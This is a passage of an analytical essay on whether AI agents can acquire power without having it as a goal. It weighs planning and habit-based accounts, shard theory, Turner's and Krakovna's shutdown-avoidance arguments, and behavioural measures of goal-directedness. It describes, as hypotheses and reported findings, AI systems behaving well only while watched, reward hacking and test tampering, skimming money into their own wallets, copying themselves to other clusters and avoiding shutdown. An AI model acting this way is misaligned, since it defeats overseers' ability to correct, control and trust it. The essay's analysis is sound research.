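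Correction also works differently on a planner. A small penalty weakens the habit agent's tendency to reserve machines, and nothing in the agent represents the penalty or tries to avoid it. Ngo and colleagues argue that a planner with broad goals and knowledge of its own situation would have two reasons to behave well during training. High reward makes its supervisors more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and makes training less likely to change its goals, since training reinforces whatever led to the reward. Once the planner predicts that people can no longer interfere, neither reason applies. Its good behavior during training would then be weak evidence of what it will do afterwards, just as the planning agent's restraint with the password lasts only while someone is watching.

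This is the best argument for reserving the term for planners, but its point about timing is weaker than it seems. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to recognise when researchers were evaluating them. They stopped an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Selection had tied the behaviour to a cue, so no program needed to foresee anything. A habit could likewise depend on whether an overseer is present, if training had rewarded different actions in each case. But a planner could work out how to get past an obstacle unlike any it met in training, while a habit could get past it only by luck. This difference matters a great deal in practice, because people faced with a dangerous system would probably try measures it had never encountered.

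### Habitual ambition and unplanned gains

Much human ambition looks more like habit than planning. A politician who remembers every name and shakes every hand in the room may have stopped calculating the benefits decades ago, but we would still say she seeks power. People also came to dominate the planet mostly through small local gains, without anyone planning centuries ahead.

A defender can reply that the politician also plans. If shaking hands started to lose her votes, she would notice and stop. Carlsmith's report allows for this, since it doesn't require an agent to plan in all circumstances. His later essay is stricter, because it requires a plan to drive the behaviour in question. By that standard, the politician isn't seeking power while she shakes hands, though she does seek it at other times. It seems more sensible to count a habit as power-seeking if the agent's planning keeps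 the habit in place because of its benefits to the agent. A language model would then qualify if it could drop its habit of reserving machines but kept it to get the machines.

Carlsmith describes simulated hide-and-seek players, trained by OpenAI, that learned to take control of blocks and ramps because these helped them win. He offers this as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful. But he admits that it isn't clear how much planning was involved, so even his own example is hard to classify.

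A more practical objection is that a definition based on plans could miss large gains of power. If many companies used copies of the habit agent, the copies might together hold a lot of computing capacity, yet a search for power-seeking systems would find none. Carlsmith recognises that his concepts might mislead, and suggests that people could, if necessary, stop talking about alignment and look at unintended or catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source.

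Defenders of the planning view can accept that these gains are dangerous and still call them something else, such as unplanned accumulation, because they need a different remedy. A limit on reservations is enough to fix the habit agent, but a planner may look for a way around it. A company that used one term for both might fix its habit agents with a limit and conclude that it knew how to handle power-seeking. This is a good reason for separate names, provided that people also track how much each system controls, since looking only for plans would miss the unplanned accumulation.

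The reply works less well for the drive agent. A limit on machines would be enough to remedy a habit, but this agent could still collect passwords and budgets. However, it couldn't plan a way around the limit or wait for the operators to stop watching, so most of the argument about planners doesn't apply to it.

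## The view that reinforcement can make power a value in itself

Carlsmith leaves aside AI systems that value power for its own sake, because including them would require a separate argument about which values training produces. Shard theory offers such an argument. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how people come to have values, and researchers also apply it to artificial neural networks. On this view, the drive agent can seek power without a plan, because training may have made it value control over resources.

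### How reward builds a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts then have more influence in similar situations, and over time the person develops a friendship shard.

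The Alignment Forum reference entry *shard theory* defines shards as computations in a brain or artificial network that activate in certain contexts and steer behaviour. When a shard's influence leads to reward, training makes that shard more likely to activate on similar inputs. A large network can contain many shards, which may favour different actions.

Shards can start out as simple reflexes. In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby learns to grab juice that it can see. Later, when the baby can keep track of juice behind its back, reward also strengthens turning around to reach it. The reflex to grab visible juice develops into a tendency to seek juice by any route the baby knows.

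The drive agent could develop in the same way. Training would first strengthen separate responses, such as reserving machines for a large simulation and requesting storage for a large data set. If the network can represent that these actions all bring more control, reward could strengthen a general tendency to favour control.

### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about policy-gradient methods, Turner argued against assuming that a system trained on reward will want reward, and will want power only as a way of getting more of it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but its training hasn't strengthened a tendency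 to press buttons, so it has no particular motive to press this one.

The fact that training selects for systems that get high reward does not show that those systems have reward as a goal. Turner points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet few people make it their aim to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, Pope argued in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text with as little error as possible, but that minimising this error is not the model's goal.

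Turner has since revised part of this view. In 2022, he thought that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws that argument for language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers it more likely that a model will come to pursue reward, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce this spontaneously.

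Turner also says that "reward hacking" refers to two different behaviours. A system might try to raise the reward number itself, for instance by rewriting the program that calculates it. Or it might complete a task in an unintended way, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into its code. He thinks nearly all the observed cases are of the second kind. In an experiment he cites, Anthropic gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. One reply to the post argues that OpenAI's o3 still seems to "want" to solve the task, in a sense that includes tampering with tests. If so, its aim is closer to reward than to what its users intend, though it isn't reward itself.

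Turner's correction also makes a drive for power somewhat more plausible. A language model's training text includes a great deal about money, influence and access to computers, so the model may already represent power when reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement would then only have to connect that representation to the model's choices.

### Turner's argument about power

In 2024, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake, as well as for anything it helps them achieve. He modelled the argument on an explanation of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

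| Step | Power | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own. | People will set up AI systems to give answers they approve of. |
| 2 | This process will strengthen and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably. | This process will strengthen and generalise flattery, because it wins approval. |
| 3 | Many tasks involve seeking power. | Many tasks involve feedback on what the AI writes. |
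| 4 | The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power. | The AI will try out flattering answers. |
| 5 | Training will repeatedly reinforce those power-seeking actions. | Training will repeatedly reinforce those answers. |
| 6 | There is a "decent chance" that the strengthened circuits favour power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit. | The strengthened circuits may favour echoing the user's beliefs as well as answering the question. |
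| Conclusion | There is a "decent chance" that the AI seeks power for itself when it can. | The AI may flatter the user. |

Up to step 5, "seeking power" need only mean acting in ways that gain control, so the argument also applies to the habit agent. Step 6 moves from what the AI does to what it favours. This step is difficult because an AI that wants machines for itself and one that borrows them to finish the user's job both reserve machines, and rewarding the reservation could strengthen either motive. Turner therefore hopes for training feedback that depends on a network's internal activity. The reward could also strengthen a habit with no motive behind it.

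An extension of the one-number agent shows why training on many tasks might favour something more general than a set of habits. Suppose the agent now handles ten kinds of job, which arrive equally often, and its log-odds of taking extra resources on jobs of kind k are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θₖ + w

Here θₖ applies only to jobs of kind k, while w applies whenever an action would increase the agent's control. Both start at zero and are added to a fixed −2.2, which gives the agent an initial 10% chance of taking the extra resources. Each job of kind k changes θₖ and w equally, but every other kind of job also changes w, so w grows ten times as fast as any θₖ. By the time the agent takes extra resources on 90% of jobs, the log-odds have risen by 4.4, with w contributing 4.0 and θₖ contributing 0.4.

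When the agent gets an eleventh kind of job, which it has never seen, its log-odds of taking extra resources are −2.2 + 4.0 = 1.8, so it takes them 86% of the time. An agent trained on only one kind of job would take them 50% of the time, and an agent without w would take them only 10% of the time.

But this calculation assumes that the shared number tracks control, when it might instead track whether an action helps to finish the job. Reinforcement would then increase it for the same reservations and also for useful actions that bring no control, so it could grow even faster. Varied training thus favors learning something general, but this doesn't show that the network learns a liking for power. A "decent chance" is about the most that Turner's premises can support.

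The parallel with sycophancy has the same limit. Chatbots flatter people, which suggests that reinforcement can spread a rewarded way of answering across many topics. But a chatbot may flatter from habit, or because it predicts that flattery will win approval, so the comparison is weak evidence that rewarded behaviour becomes a value in itself.

### From a bias to a motive

Turner describes a weak and a strong version of a power-seeking shard. With the weak version, an AI buys slightly more computing time than it needs "just in case" and bargains so aggressively that it damages business relationships. When it earns money online for its user, it moves a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner considers this annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. Apart from the Bitcoin transfers, he thinks the behavior looks more like a statistical bias than a motive, since each decision could be an innocent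 mistake.

In the strong version, the AI copies itself to another cluster in case something happens to the original. It may explain that its current set-up could be interrupted and that a copy would help it serve the user better. In a person, we would call this motivated reasoning. The AI might care about people and believe it is loyal to them, yet keep taking money and computing time as a precaution. Turner argues that this doesn't require a secret long-term plan. He also warns that if another AI with the same tendency checks the transcript, its judgement may be compromised too.

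The weak version could describe either the habit agent or the drive agent. Both buy too much computing time, but the habit agent would have no reason to open a Bitcoin wallet unless training had rewarded that particular action. The strong version describes an AI that does more than the drive agent, because an AI that copies itself as a precaution has predicted that its current set-up might fail. Such an AI resembles the planning agent, except that some of its plans pursue power as an end in itself.

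Unlike the habit agent, the drive agent has a motive for gaining control, but it has no plan for getting or using it. In ordinary speech, a hungry animal seeks food whether or not it can plan a meal. The drive agent relates to control in much the same way, so it seems more natural to say that it has power as a goal, and to count only the habit agent as a clear case of acquiring power without that goal. If a goal must be something an agent plans to bring about, however, the drive agent also acquires power without having it as a goal.

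But the drive agent's goal may be a poor guide to actual power. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they provide. For example, it isn't obvious whether an administrator's password brings more power than a larger budget. The drive agent's internal signal has to rank them anyway, and the ranking depends on what training happened to reward. The agent might prefer a lot of useless storage to a password that would give it control of the whole cluster.

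Pope's account of human values suggests another way a habit could resemble a motive. On AXRP, he says that people's values affect which plans occur to them as well as how they compare those plans. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion throwing her body clear, though both would get her out. A model that plans might likewise start by generating plans to acquire extra resources, because such plans had worked before, even if it gave power no weight when comparing them.

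Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that easy and familiar plans also come to mind first, and that we wouldn't call all of these tendencies values. Pope replied that values differ from other tendencies partly because people endorse them, in themselves and in one another. By that standard, an AI's tendency to take resources would be a value only if the AI, or others whose opinion shaped it, approved of the tendency. The drive agent can't reflect on its tendencies, so its preference for control is a value only in a looser sense of the word, in which a value is any learned influence that steers choices in a consistent direction.

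It is also unclear how long a drive would operate without planning. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion about models that reason in writing, one participant argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but may fail for smarter, more reflective ones. Competition among a system's shards might end with the system consistently pursuing one goal or a few. Another participant notes that this may not contradict shard theory, since a summary of its claims says that the more strategic shards will take over. If a drive for control were among the shards that prevailed, the system would become a planner that valued power.

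### Gwern's objection

Turner's argument led him to predict that AI agents will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that don't appear to belong to a larger plan. He admitted that these predictions were vague, but said that their failure would be at least some evidence against his argument. He expected them to apply to systems built by 2027.

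Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented that both predictions seemed to have come true already, and that neither required an intrinsic desire for power. A capable agent has to handle many kinds of tasks in changing conditions. It makes sense for such an agent to keep some savings or buy a little extra computing time, even if it can't say what they will be for, just as people buy insurance they usually don't need. It also has to keep going when a machine fails or a price rises, or it will be of little use.

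Gwern also did not think it mattered if small circuits in the network produced power-seeking behavior without reference to any plan. Deliberation has to stop somewhere. A muscle contracts automatically in response to a nerve signal, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. Similarly, a circuit that automatically triggers resource acquisition might be how the agent carries out a sensible policy of caution.

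A reader sent this passage to Turner and posted a paraphrase of his answer. Turner thought Gwern had placed the desire at the wrong level. In his view, the larger agent desires power, without any broader plan that calls for it, and the circuits are parts of that agent rather than little agents with desires of their own. Gwern couldn't follow this and asked whether someone else could explain it better. Another commenter still thought the behaviour sounded instrumental, but suggested that an AI might seek too much power simply because seeking power had worked so often.

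Gwern is right that small circuits need not contain reasons. But a tendency can arise because it is useful and then persist where it isn't. Animals evolved an appetite for sugar because sugar kept them alive, and people still eat cake when they know it is bad for them. Suppose the job-running agent understands that a job can use at most 20 machines and that it will have no other use for extra ones. Caution then gives it no reason to take 40. If it takes 40 because it favours having more, its desire for machines is intrinsic, even though training produced that desire because machines used to help.

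Gwern's objection to the predictions is harder to answer. A cautious agent would also gain resources in unfamiliar situations without any visible plan, so this behaviour doesn't favour Turner's explanation. Turner would need a prediction about situations where the agent knows that more control would not help.

### A theorem about trained agents

Thorstad and Turner object to the earlier theorems on the grounds that we can learn little about which reward functions training selects by counting them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training by counting only goals that fit what the agent learned to do. They ask how many of these goals would lead the agent to avoid being shut down in a new situation.

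They represent a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the trainers used. A goal is training-compatible if everything the trained agent does in the situations it met during training is optimal for that goal. For the agent that learned to play CoinRun, both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are training-compatible, because its training levels always had the coin at the end. We can't tell from the agent's training record which goal it has learned.

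The agent now faces a situation that it never met in training. It can shut down, which ends the episode, or go somewhere else. Krakovna and Kramar assume that none of the states it can reach from here appeared in training. The training record therefore doesn't limit how much a goal values these states, so rearranging their values always produces another training-compatible goal.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent can shut down only once but can return to some other states again and again. Let r(off) be the value of the shutdown state and r(i) the value of a state i that the agent can keep revisiting. V is the expected number of visits to state i, with later visits counting for less. If the agent cares enough about the future, V is greater than 1. When shutting down is optimal,

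r(off) ≥ V · r(i)

Suppose we swap the values r(i) and r(off). Going to state i is now worth V · r(off), which is more than r(i), the new value of shutting down. So the swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. If there are n such states, the matching argument from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown.

For example, suppose the agent can either shut down or stay indefinitely in one of three other states, each with a V of 10. If the shutdown state has a value of 30 and the others have values of 2, 1 and 0, the best of the others is worth 2 × 10 = 20 in total, so the agent shuts down. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four states. The agent shuts down only in the 6 that give 30 to the shutdown state, and avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters.

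Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from those consistent with it. They need both assumptions to conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. They list both as simplifications that future work should examine, along with non-negative rewards and the complete break between training and the new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that the theorem replaces one idealisation with another, since agents no longer have to be optimal for the original reward but must still have learned some goal consistent with training.

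That requirement excludes the habit agent, whose behaviour in a new situation depends on how its network happens to respond to an unfamiliar input. The drive agent is a doubtful case, because it favours control but doesn't compare the long-run value of staying on with that of shutting down. The theorem fits the planning agent best.

### Turner and Krakovna's disagreement

Turner objected to the theorem in a discussion below the forum version of the paper. He also said there that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on his own power-seeking theorems. He thought that training was unlikely to choose at random among compatible goals, and gave an example from his work on a network that guides a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to head for the top right, where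 it searched for cheese more strongly.

Turner had predicted this by assuming that the network would develop motivations related to things that had regularly accompanied reward. The result would have been very improbable if the network's goal had been drawn at random from all those compatible with training, because such goals can assign any values to new mazes. One might reward only the bottom-left square, for instance, and most would lead the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right.

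Krakovna agreed that the compatible set can't predict how a network will behave in general, but argued that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. Turner accepted that this followed from her assumptions, but mainly objected that the assumptions were unlikely to be true. His objection seems right. If training doesn't choose goals at random in new mazes, there is little reason to trust a fraction that assumes random choice when the new situation involves shutdown. But the maze result isn't reassuring about power either. The mouse went to the corner because the corner had regularly accompanied reward, and in many tasks extra machines and wider access would also accompany reward. Turner still expects agents whose goals take the form of shards to seek power instrumentally, though he doesn't think this theorem gives a reason to expect it.

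Another commenter thought Turner was reading too much into the word "goal". A network can behave optimally for some reward function without containing that function, and the theorem depends only on the behaviour. Turner replied that nearly any behaviour can be described afterwards as optimal for some reward function, but that this doesn't help predict what a network will do next. Krakovna agreed with the commenter and offered to reword the paper's reference to internal representations.

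In her first reply to Turner, Krakovna asked what he would put in place of reward functions. She understood what kind of object a utility function is, but not whether a shard was a policy, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or something else. Turner answered that he wasn't proposing another formalism, and later added that it is better to be informal and right than formal and wrong. Krakovna pointed out that vague terms make it hard to tell who is right. He agreed that shard theory needed more precision and hoped to find it by studying networks directly. In the maze network, for example, strong activity at certain places inside the network draws the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Turner calls this a partial encoding of a goal.

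Each of Krakovna's suggestions fits a different agent. The habit agent's rule is a small policy that operates when a familiar job begins. The drive agent's signal is more like a utility function, since it ranks available actions by how much control they bring. Both meet the usual definition of a shard, because both are learned computations that steer behaviour when certain contexts activate them. Finding a "power-seeking shard" in a network would therefore not show whether the network had a motive.

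## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts what a system does

Shard theorists look for an agent's goals among the computations inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from behaviour instead. In his view, a system wants something if people can reliably predict a great deal of what it does by supposing that it wants that thing, has beliefs about how to get it, and acts sensibly on both. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. (The AI researcher Alex Mallen similarly uses "motivation" for a model that predicts behaviour.)

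We can predict simple systems without assuming they have goals. Physics is enough to predict a falling stone, and an alarm clock can be predicted from its design. A chess program is too complicated for most people to predict in either way, but they do quite well by assuming that it wants to win and will look for good moves. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires, even for people, is just being predictable in this way.

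A system can therefore have a goal without a separate mechanism for it. Dennett would even take the intentional stance towards a thermostat and say that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "thinks" the room is colder. An operator who assumes that the habit agent wants machines will correctly predict what it does on nearly every job in its queue. So on a generous reading of Dennett, the habit agent has power as a goal, even though nothing in it represents power.

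Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter standard. An animal looks for food in various ways, in response to many sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food identifies what they have in common. In a thermostat, one mechanism explains everything that talk of wanting would explain. The habit agent resembles the thermostat, because a single rule about familiar jobs accounts for all its reservations. The drive agent is more like the animal, since it gains control through passwords, budgets and machines. But one internal signal underlies all these actions, so on a strict reading of Bennett's condition the drive agent would lose its goal as soon as someone found the signal, which seems backwards.

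### Would the agent change if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a causal definition. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently, provided it had some way of learning about the change. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would set a different price if it discovered that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

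Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether "the system" includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as it did before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The trained policy can't adapt once its parameters stop changing, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

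They therefore separate changes before a policy is chosen from changes afterwards. Suppose the one-number agent from the first section is already reserving extra machines on 90% of jobs when those machines stop helping.

| What happens after the change | Chance of reserving extra machines |
|---|---|
| Training has ended | 90% |
| Training continues with the existing agent | About 90%, apart from random drift |
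| Training starts again from the beginning | About 10%, apart from random drift |

The policy changes only if training starts again from scratch, because the habit never forms if reserving machines doesn't raise the success rate. Under the definition, the training process is then an agent and the finished habit agent isn't. A researcher who only continued the training would see no adaptation and might conclude that the process wasn't an agent either. *Discovering Agents* avoids this case in its formal results by assuming that an agent always finds the best policy for its new conditions and breaks ties in a fixed order, but training that makes small adjustments to an old habit may not do either.

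An agent with fixed parameters can still adapt to a change if its input describes that change. The planning agent adapts when told that machines no longer help, and the drive agent adapts when told that the reservation command no longer brings machines. Both would therefore count as agents without any retraining.

Kenton and colleagues also have a way of telling ends from means. In their example, a mouse looking for cheese walks on ice and sometimes slides the opposite way from the one it chose. If sliding became more likely than not, the mouse would start choosing the other direction, but only if its position still affected whether it got the cheese. Its position is a means, and the cheese is the end. Now suppose that machines no longer affected whether jobs finish. The drive agent would still respond to changes in which command brings machines, so machines are an end for it. The planning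 agent would have no reason to respond, so machines are only a means for it.

This result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the model of the situation omits whether jobs finish, the machines count as the planning agent's final goal. Operators who recorded only reservations could then conclude that the agent valued power for its own sake.

### How much better than chance does a goal predict?

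MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton's definition makes agency all or nothing. It can also give different answers for the same mouse, depending on how a researcher labels the variables. They instead measure goal-directedness by degree. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal.

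To calculate the score, a researcher chooses a candidate goal and works out what an agent pursuing it would do at each level of competence. At each level, the model policy is the most random one that achieves that much of the goal, so that it assumes nothing else about the agent. The score for a single decision is

highest average, over the model policies m, of ln m(a | s) − ln(1/k)

where a is the action the system actually took in situation s, and k is the number of actions available. For a series of decisions, the researcher adds up the terms. The unit is the nat, and an advantage of one nat means that a hypothesis made the observed behaviour about 2.7 times as probable.

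For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

The same kind of comparison applies to the job-running agent. Suppose the operators examine 20 jobs. Extra machines would help with 10 of them and make no difference to the other 10, and the agent reserves extra machines for nine jobs in each group. The last column of the table shows the sum of the log probabilities that each hypothesis assigned to the agent's choices.

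| Hypothesis | Predicted reservations where machines help | Predicted reservations where they don't | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the job done and avoids waste | 90% | 10% | −24.1 |
| It wants the job done and doesn't mind waste | 90% | 50% | −10.2 |
| It wants machines | 90% | 90% | −6.5 |
| It reserves machines whenever a job starts | 90% | 90% | −6.5 |
| It chooses at random | 50% | 50% | −13.9 |

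The hypothesis "it wants machines" predicts this record better than "it wants the job done and avoids waste" by about 17.6 nats, making the record about 43 million times as probable. The size of the gap depends on the assumption about waste. An agent that wanted only finished jobs and didn't care how many machines it used would have no preference on jobs where machines make no difference. "It wants machines" predicts the record better than that hypothesis by only 3.7 nats, a factor of about 40.

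But the rule "reserve machines whenever a job starts" predicts the record exactly as well as "it wants machines". Collecting more jobs of these two kinds wouldn't help, because both hypotheses give every choice the same probability. The record is strong evidence that the agent isn't trying to finish jobs frugally, but no evidence about whether it has a goal or a habit. To choose between them, the operators would need to observe the agent in different situations or have a reason to favour one hypothesis from the start. The rule is simpler, since it doesn't involve beliefs or desires. "It wants machines" is a stronger claim, because it also implies that the agent would use some other command if that were how to get them.

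On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the agent scores about 0.37 nats per job for wanting machines and 0.18 for wanting finished jobs regardless of waste. It scores zero for wanting to finish jobs without waste, because the model policies always include random choice, which here predicts the agent's behavior better than any policy that pursues that goal, however weakly.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that these scores apply only to the situations in which they were measured. Suppose the old command now books meeting rooms, a new command reserves machines, and the agent must issue one or the other for every job. The habit agent issues the old command nine times in ten. Its score for wanting machines is still 0.37, because a system that consistently misses a target scores as high as one that consistently hits it. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could make the score negative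 when a system consistently misses. The habit agent's score would then change from 0.37 to −0.37, although the agent itself had not changed.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Turner's point that nearly any behaviour is optimal for some reward function is a problem for predictive measures too. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a goal about its own actions. They suggest measuring only goals about outcomes, or penalising complicated goals. Restricting the goals to outcomes helps little with the habit agent, because issuing the command and getting the machines nearly always go together on the ordinary system. The agent's score for wanting machines is therefore close to the highest score, which it would get trivially for a goal of issuing the command.

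Even a goal about outcomes can be too narrow. In one experiment, an agent moves around a grid with a cliff along one side, and its reward comes from reaching any square in a goal region. When the researchers enlarged the region, the best policy still headed for the nearest squares in it. The goal "reach those particular squares" then predicted the agent's movements better than the goal the researchers had rewarded.

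Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem is unavoidable. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. They also imagine a maze where every route leads to a black hole. A mouse wandering there at random can't be distinguished from one that wants to reach the black hole. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system, and that a score measures only how well a particular way of modelling the system fits it.

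The job-running agent might want machines for engineering jobs, machines in general, or control over anything useful. All three descriptions fit its logs, but only the last gives the operators a reason to protect the administrator's password. Dennett's approach allows several descriptions of the same system, as long as each predicts well. This causes the operators problems only when the descriptions predict different behavior, as these three do in situations that the logs don't cover.

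Knowing the goal wouldn't entirely solve this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI could have either of two internal models, which agree on everything an observer could see in the original patients but differ for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. For these new patients, the first treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40% under one model, while under the other the rates are 20% and 80%. An observer who knew the AI's exact goal, but not which model it used, couldn't predict its choice.

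Their general result, however, is that an observer can sometimes prove that an agent will avoid a certain action in a new environment, especially if the new conditions were already common in the old one. But the proof assumes that the agent acts on an accurate model of how its actions worked in the old environment. The habit agent has no such model, so the proof wouldn't apply to it.

### Measuring goals in language models

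An AI system may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's skills on parts of a task and estimating how well it would do on the whole task if it used them fully. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

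In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when they had to estimate heights as only one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

The formula can't be used to find a goal that nobody gave the system, which limits its use for detecting power-seeking. On jobs where extra machines help, an agent that decides at random whether to reserve them would finish 80% of the jobs, and one that always reserves them would finish 90%. An agent that reserves them on nine jobs in ten finishes 88%, so it scores 0.8, whether it acts from habit or from a plan. On jobs where the machines make no difference, every policy finishes 90%. The formula then divides zero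 by zero, so wasteful reservations have no effect on the score. Everitt and colleagues note a similar limitation in a simpler measure, which counts how many measurements a model takes. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action, so a high count could reflect either persistence or habit.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested more directly whether a model would be drawn to something useless. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

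This resembles a job-running agent reserving machines it doesn't need. Adding a slight desire for keys to the model's assigned goal would improve predictions of its route. A learned tendency to drift towards keys would predict the same route, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the model has a goal or a habit, just as the operators' 20 jobs don't settle it for the agent.

### Does a goal have to be represented inside?

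A realist about goals would say that a goal can predict what a system does without the system having that goal. The rock that blocks the pipe does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do, but it isn't trying to do anything. The philosopher Ned Block made a related argument about intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list written in advance by its programmers. It would pass any test of conversation up to a certain length, but Block denied that it was intelligent. A similar list could contain the planning agent's choice for every possible job. Someone taking the intentional stance could predict the list's output perfectly, even though the list would never predict or compare anything.

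*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) moves somewhat closer to realism by adding a condition to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which it otherwise adopts. The condition is that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. The planning agent clearly meets it, and the drive agent probably does too, since it has to register which actions bring control. The habit agent and Block's list do not meet it.

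Researchers can find representations in a real network, but interpreting them is hard. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, the classifiers placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the classifiers had read. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the matches must be due to chance, though, since there are only four possible moves and two may be equally good.

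The classifiers could also recover part of the model's plan. From its internal activity before it began to reason in writing, they correctly predicted its first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But when the researchers edited the internal activity as if the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer of the network at once. They had found information about the goal but had not established how the model uses it. A model can also represent a square without wanting to reach it. Similarly, the habit agent's network might contain a detailed record of every machine in the cluster, even if that record had no effect on the agent's reservations.

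Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable internal form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a hard test, because networks can store the same skill in very different arrangements of parameters, and the result is little evidence about whether goals can be read from the activity of a single network. They also cite research on mice, whose brains seem to track progress through a task instead of representing a specific goal. If so, requiring an explicit representation might exclude some animals that plainly pursue things.

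Dennett replied that the patterns are real even if nobody can point to them inside the system. In "True Believers", an essay in *The Intentional Stance*, he imagines a Martian who can predict human affairs only by tracking every physical particle. A person who overhears a phone call about dinner can predict, without tracking any particles, that a guest will arrive with the host. The Martian would find it miraculous that this prediction came true, because the host could have taken countless routes home. The Martian would be missing the fact that people's wants and beliefs make the same result likely despite all sorts of disturbances.

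This reply deals with the rock example better than the list example, since a rock produces its result in only one size of pipe. The list would handle every disturbance foreseen by the people who wrote it, but only because they had worked out a sensible response to each one. The pattern in its behaviour therefore comes from their planning, just as a thermostat's usefulness comes from its designers. No trained network could store a separate answer for every situation it might meet. A network that kept gaining control in many unfamiliar situations, by many different methods, would have to contain something more compact than a list, and "it wants control" might be the best short description of it.

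The habit agent shows no such pattern, since it gains machines by one method and only while that method works. A predictive theorist can therefore say that it wants machines in a very weak sense, one that helps forecast next week's queue. The theorist also has good reason to examine the agent's network, because its contents help predict what the agent will do in untested situations.

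## Does training reinforce the acquisition of access and resources?

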